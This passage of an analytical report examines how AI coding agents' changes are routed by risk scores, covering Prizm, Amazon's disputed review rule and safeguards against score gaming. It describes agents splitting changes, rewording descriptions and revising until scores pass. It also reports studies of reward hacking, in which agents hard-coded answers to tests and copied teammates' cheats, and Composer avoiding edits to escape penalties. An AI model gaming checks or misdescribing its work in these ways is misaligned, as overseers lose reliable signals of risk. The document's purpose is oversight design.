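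Salesforce built a review system, Prizm, in response. Prizm groups edits by purpose, whereas most review tools list them file by file. If an agent changed the payment retry code, the checkout page and a configuration file for the same purpose, a reviewer could see all three edits together. Prizm also adds information from past defects and earlier changes, flags lines that may be risky and shows why it flagged them. Analysing a large change can take up to five minutes, so Prizm does it in the background.

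This approach fits the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which programmers found more defects when they saw the history of the code. It also avoids the main danger of automatic landing, because a person still reviews changes labelled low-risk. But because people still have to handle every change, Prizm can relieve a shortage of reviewers only by making each review faster. Appajodu and Boyapati give no defect or incident rates, so it is not clear whether reviewers now catch more defects.

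### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon's website and shopping app had gone down for nearly six hours that month, which the company blamed on an erroneous software deployment. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

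Amazon disputes this account. It says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The company also says it introduced no new approval requirements. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

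Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document for the meeting. The earlier version named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Public evidence does not show whether Amazon wanted to play down the role of AI or found that the first version was wrong. It also does not show whether the sign-off rule was a proposal that Amazon dropped or an instruction that applied only to some teams.

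Amazon and the Financial Times had already disagreed about the cause of a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. The newspaper blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the failure affected one service in one of 39 regions. Both explanations could be partly right, because an agent can do more damage if it has permissions it should not have. A code reviewer might never see misconfigured access controls, since they can occur without a code change.

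The reported rule would be a crude way to find risky changes, whether or not Amazon ever enforced it. In the open-source comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, knowing whether an agent wrote a change was barely better than guessing at predicting whether it would need a fix. The rule would have exempted senior engineers, who can also submit faulty AI-written code. It would have covered trivial edits as well as dangerous ones, and as more engineers used AI, senior staff would have had less time for each approval. Even in the incident that Amazon acknowledges, a second engineer would have helped only by noticing that the advice was wrong.

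NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon also planned a 90-day safety reset that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. This measure fits the cost arithmetic better than the sign-off rule does because it depends on the size of the possible loss, not on who wrote the change.

By November 2026, Amazon had also revised its role guidelines for software engineers (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*). The new guidelines put more weight on results for customers than on how much engineers use AI. This might make engineers less inclined to submit AI-written code just to show that they use the tools.

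## Could agents learn to look low-risk?

When a company automatically merges changes with low risk scores, agents whose changes score low get more of their work merged. Even if nobody intends any deception, three ordinary practices could then push agents towards changes that score low, whether or not those changes are safe.

### Three routes from the score to the agent

An agent could learn to look low-risk most directly from feedback on its scores. Suppose the online shop's agent submits its payment-retry change, sees that the score is too high for automatic landing, and revises the change until it passes. Meta already gives human authors this kind of feedback through a review tool, described by Abreu and colleagues, that shows a blocked change's score, the reasons for it and actions that could lower it. A developer might revise a change once or twice in response, but an agent can keep revising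 for as long as the company pays for the computing.

A score can also affect agents that never see it, because people choose the agents' prompts and models. The shop's engineers might try ten prompts for updating software libraries and keep the one whose changes land automatically most often. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that larger agent changes were less likely to merge, so a team that selected prompts by merge rate would probably end up with smaller changes without realizing it had selected for size.

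The third route is training. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward, and some companies already base the reward on users' approval. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. If a company rewarded quick merging, the risk score would influence training even if the model never saw it, because low-scoring changes merge faster.

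### A lower score with the same risk

Some ways of lowering a score make the change safer, and others don't.

| What the agent does | Likely effect on the score | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an unrelated clean-up | Falls | Falls, because less code can fail |
| Adds a switch that turns the new code off | May not move | Same chance of a fault, smaller loss |
| Splits one change into three that land together | Falls for each part | Same |
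| Describes the change as routine | Falls if the model reads descriptions | Same |

Suppose the shop reviews every change with a risk above 2%, and the retry change has a risk of 3%. If the agent splits it into three parts with 1% risk each, all three land without review, and the chance that at least one does harm is still about 3% (1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%). Splitting can reduce the damage if the parts land days apart, because engineers can then find and undo the faulty one more easily, but it does little if they land within the same minute.

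Change size may be an especially misleading sign of risk. Large code changes may be risky partly because difficult tasks take many lines, and writing the same solution in fewer lines would lower the predicted risk without making the task easier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper on training language models, describes a similar problem with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that grades answers may learn to give longer ones higher grades, and selecting for those grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

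### How revision weakens the score

Suppose the invented company has 10,000 changes, 100 of them harmful, and a predictor that flags 60% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones. As before, review stops half of the harmful changes it covers. The agent can now revise each flagged change up to twice before a person looks at it, and each revision gives the change a fresh chance of passing the predictor. Cosmetic revisions leave any fault in place, while useful revisions remove half of the remaining faults each time.

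| | Changes sent to review | Flags that are correct | Harmful changes landing without review | Harmful changes that get through in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 1,050 | 6% | 40 | 70 |
| Cosmetic revisions | 32 | 69% | 78 | 89 |
| Useful revisions | 17 | 33% | 56 | 58 |

Without revisions, a change that passes is 55% less likely than the average change to be harmful. After cosmetic revisions, it is only 21% less likely, and the predictor's recall falls from 60% to 22%. But its precision rises because harmless changes almost always pass by the third attempt, so a team that monitored only precision would conclude that the predictor had improved.

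Useful revisions reduce the total harm even though more harmful changes land without review. In this example, each round of revision has to remove about 29% of the remaining faults to do as well as no revision. If the company counts the money it saves on reviews, about 20% is enough. An agent that fixes faults in response to a score may be worth having, but the company can't tell from the scores whether the agent is fixing faults.

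The example probably exaggerates how easily an agent can lower its risk score with cosmetic edits. If the score depended mainly on which files a change touches, rewording a comment would barely affect it.

### Goodhart's law and its exceptions

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this, all of which could affect a risk score.

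In the "regressional" case, some changes get the lowest scores because they are safe and others because the predictor happens to underestimate their risk, so choosing the lowest scores also selects for errors. In the "extremal" case, selection leads to changes unlike any in the training data, such as hundreds of five-line edits to one file in a day. In the "causal" case, someone alters an input that is correlated with safety but doesn't cause it. For example, careful developers may write long test plans, but lengthening a test plan doesn't repair the code. In the "adversarial" case, someone with different goals manipulates the measure to serve those goals.

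Choosing prompts by their risk scores can reduce real risk even though it also selects for errors in the scores. Suppose a team compares many prompts, and the real differences in risk and the score's errors follow independent normal distributions with variances *a* and *b*. On average, the real improvement is then *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the apparent one. If *a* and *b* are equal, prompts that score two points better than average are really one point better on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that as selection becomes stricter in cases like this, the correlation between measure and goal weakens among the selected items, but the goal keeps improving.

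The result can reverse if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. If 99 prompts have accurate scores and one produces dangerous changes that the predictor rates safest of all, a team that picks the prompt with the lowest risk score will always pick the dangerous one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already proved that the size of rare errors determines the outcome, and Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which stricter selection drives the goal towards its worst value. Large errors seem possible in code, since the CodeBERT predictor described earlier did almost as well when researchers reversed the direction of every edit. These proofs cover only selection, not deliberate attempts to fool the measure.

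### Gaming as a calculated response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models deliberate gaming as a two-player game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, and the other alters an input whenever the benefit of acceptance outweighs the effort or expense of altering it. In the paper's example, a school favours applicants from homes with many books because the number of books predicts success. Parents who know this can buy books to improve their child's chances of admission, even if nobody reads them.

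The model makes four main assumptions: the second player knows the rule, both players know how much each alteration reduces the second player's payoff, the second player always maximizes that payoff, and the correct decision depends on the original input. The last assumption limits the model to cosmetic changes, because an agent that really repairs its code changes the correct decision.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to build a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that this form is rarely realistic, because it means that for any two inputs, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

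Even so, the model can help a company decide which inputs to trust. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to malware would defeat the message's purpose. Similarly, an agent can easily rewrite the description of a code change, but it can't change how the shop retries payments without changing the behavior of the shop's payment code.

A classifier can become much less accurate if its design ignores gaming. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, a 2021 study, a spam classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once simulated users could alter their inputs. Guessing would have achieved 50%. Those users calculated their best response exactly, so a coding agent that sees only an occasional score would probably reduce accuracy less.

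### When retraining settles down

A company could try to keep up with changes in its agents' behavior by retraining the predictor. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this works. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. A high risk score on a code change is meant to make the predicted harm less likely, because the change then gets more oversight.

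Suppose one kind of change would do harm 6% of the time without review, and reviewers work harder on higher scores, so that the share of faults they stop is ten times the score. At a score of 6%, they stop 60% of the faults, and the recorded harm rate is 2.4%. Retraining on that record lowers the score to 2.4%, so reviewers stop only 24% of the faults and the recorded rate rises to about 4.6%. The swings shrink with each retraining, and the score settles at 3.75%. If the share stopped were instead twenty times the score, capped at 100%, the score would keep alternating between 6% and zero.

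Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves like a bowl with a single lowest point. They also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Routing agent-written code may break all of these conditions. If an agent finds a phrase that lowers its risk score, it could use that phrase in thousands of changes at once. The company may also replace the agent next month, which could change the data even if the risk model stays the same, and neural networks rarely have a bowl-shaped error curve.

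A settled score can still be misleading. In the example, the harm rate is 3.75% when reviewers check the changes, but it would rise to 6% if those changes landed automatically. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) also notes that a model can be stable under retraining yet far from the best available.

### Evidence from people who see a score

None of the studies described here measures whether coding agents adapt to a change-risk score. The evidence comes from people who saw such scores and from agents that gamed other measures.

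In Meta's trial of an extra reviewer, more of the flagged changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Paraspatki and colleagues say that developers often reworked a flagged change to get it under the threshold, which also spared them the extra review. They treat the lower score as confirmation that the risk had fallen, but acknowledge that the score is a model's output and not an observed outcome. Some of the rework probably removed faults, because reviewers also commented more. Without incident data, nobody can tell how much the risk fell.

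### Descriptions that don't match the code

Meta's language model reads a change's title and test plan as well as its code, so an inaccurate description could distort the score. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 agent changes and flagged 1.7% for descriptions that badly mismatched the code. Their method compares the description's length, the file types it mentions and the stated task with the edits. A manual check of 600 changes showed that the method caught only 55% of the bad mismatches and that 74% of its flags were correct. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of bad mismatches is about 2.4%.

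Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed work the agent hadn't done, and in 22% it left out significant edits. Omissions matter more for routing because they can make a change look smaller or safer than it is. Another 19% had generic or unfinished text, which suggests interrupted work more than an attempt to mislead.

Reviewers accepted only 28% of the changes whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, compared with 80% of the others. This is reassuring for teams with reviewers, but changes that land automatically would skip this check. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, another 2026 study, found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly more closely than people's did. That is an average, so an individual description can still leave out something important, such as the deletion of a spending limit.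 Neither study shows agents wording their descriptions to get a lower risk score.

### Agents that game their graders

Reward hacking means earning a good grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents did this, for example by writing code that returns exactly the answer a test expects.

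Vaid's own experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were told not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who weren't given that information, 4 of 68 cheated, but they also worked in teams, unlike the first group. A company that tells its agents which scores allow automatic landing would be giving them similar information.

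Cheating also spread between agents. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the spread but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. A codebase is also a shared record, because agents read earlier changes for examples.

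The experiments don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and honest code could never pass every test. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But routing changes by predicted risk can put an agent in a similar position, since an edit to payment code may be rated high-risk however well the agent writes it.

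Cursor's experience is the closest to the training route. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. Composer also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands from training.

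Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the reward, because users notice when a tool stops helping. That argument is weaker for a risk score, because a fault in a change that looked safe can stay hidden for months, whereas a user notices within minutes that an agent keeps asking questions.

### Safeguards and their costs

Hiding the risk score from the agent that wrote a change prevents the agent from using the score as feedback, but it also removes a useful warning. A company could instead give the agent specific facts, such as a file's history of incidents, without revealing the score or the threshold. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. An agent with access to the codebase may be able to see which changes were merged without review.

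Another option is to route each change by the highest score any of its versions received. In the revision example, this would send the original 1,050 changes to review and restore recall to 60%, but reviewers would also have to check changes that the agent had already repaired.

Even if the risk score is removed from the training data, rewarding fast merges can still teach the agent to seek low scores, because low-scoring changes get less review and can merge sooner. The company could instead reward changes that go 60 days without a revert, but it would wait two months for feedback that Composer now gets within an hour. Rewarding merges regardless of speed would not be an adequate substitute. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, a 2026 study of 717 agent changes, concluded that whether changes are merged or rejected is not enough to judge an agent. A company that buys its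 agent from another firm may not know what the training rewarded.

Judging related changes together counters splitting. If the shop combines all the changes an agent makes for one request, the three 1% parts again have a risk of 2.97% and go to a reviewer. It can be hard to decide which changes belong together. Thirty unrelated edits with a risk of 0.1% each also have a combined risk of about 3%, but reviewing them separately at $100 each would cost ten times the losses it prevented. Grouping by request keeps most unrelated edits apart, provided the company's tools record which request led to each change.

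Fixed rules based on a change's possible consequences are the hardest safeguard to game. If a person must approve every payment change, an agent can't avoid that review by getting a low risk score. At the invented company, a rule covering 5% of changes would cost $50,000 in reviews. Rules that list folders can still miss payment logic in a shared library.

The remaining safeguard is to compare scores with later outcomes, including the results of random audits. Small shifts are expensive to detect this way. In the revision example, cosmetic edits raise the harm rate among passing changes from 0.45% to 0.79%. Even if reviewers caught every fault and the company knew the old rate exactly, it would need roughly 3,000 audits for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If reviewers caught half of the faults, it would need about 6,000 audits, costing $600,000. The extra harm in the example costs about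 $384,000 per 10,000 changes, so auditing on that scale would be worth the money only if the company landed many more than 10,000 changes.

Other signs take less work to monitor. A company can count how many changes pass only after resubmission, and check whether scores cluster just below the threshold. It can also keep a second predictor, with different inputs, that nobody uses for routing, training or choosing prompts. If the main score falls for months while the second score and the revert rate stay the same, the agents have probably learned to score lower without writing safer changes.
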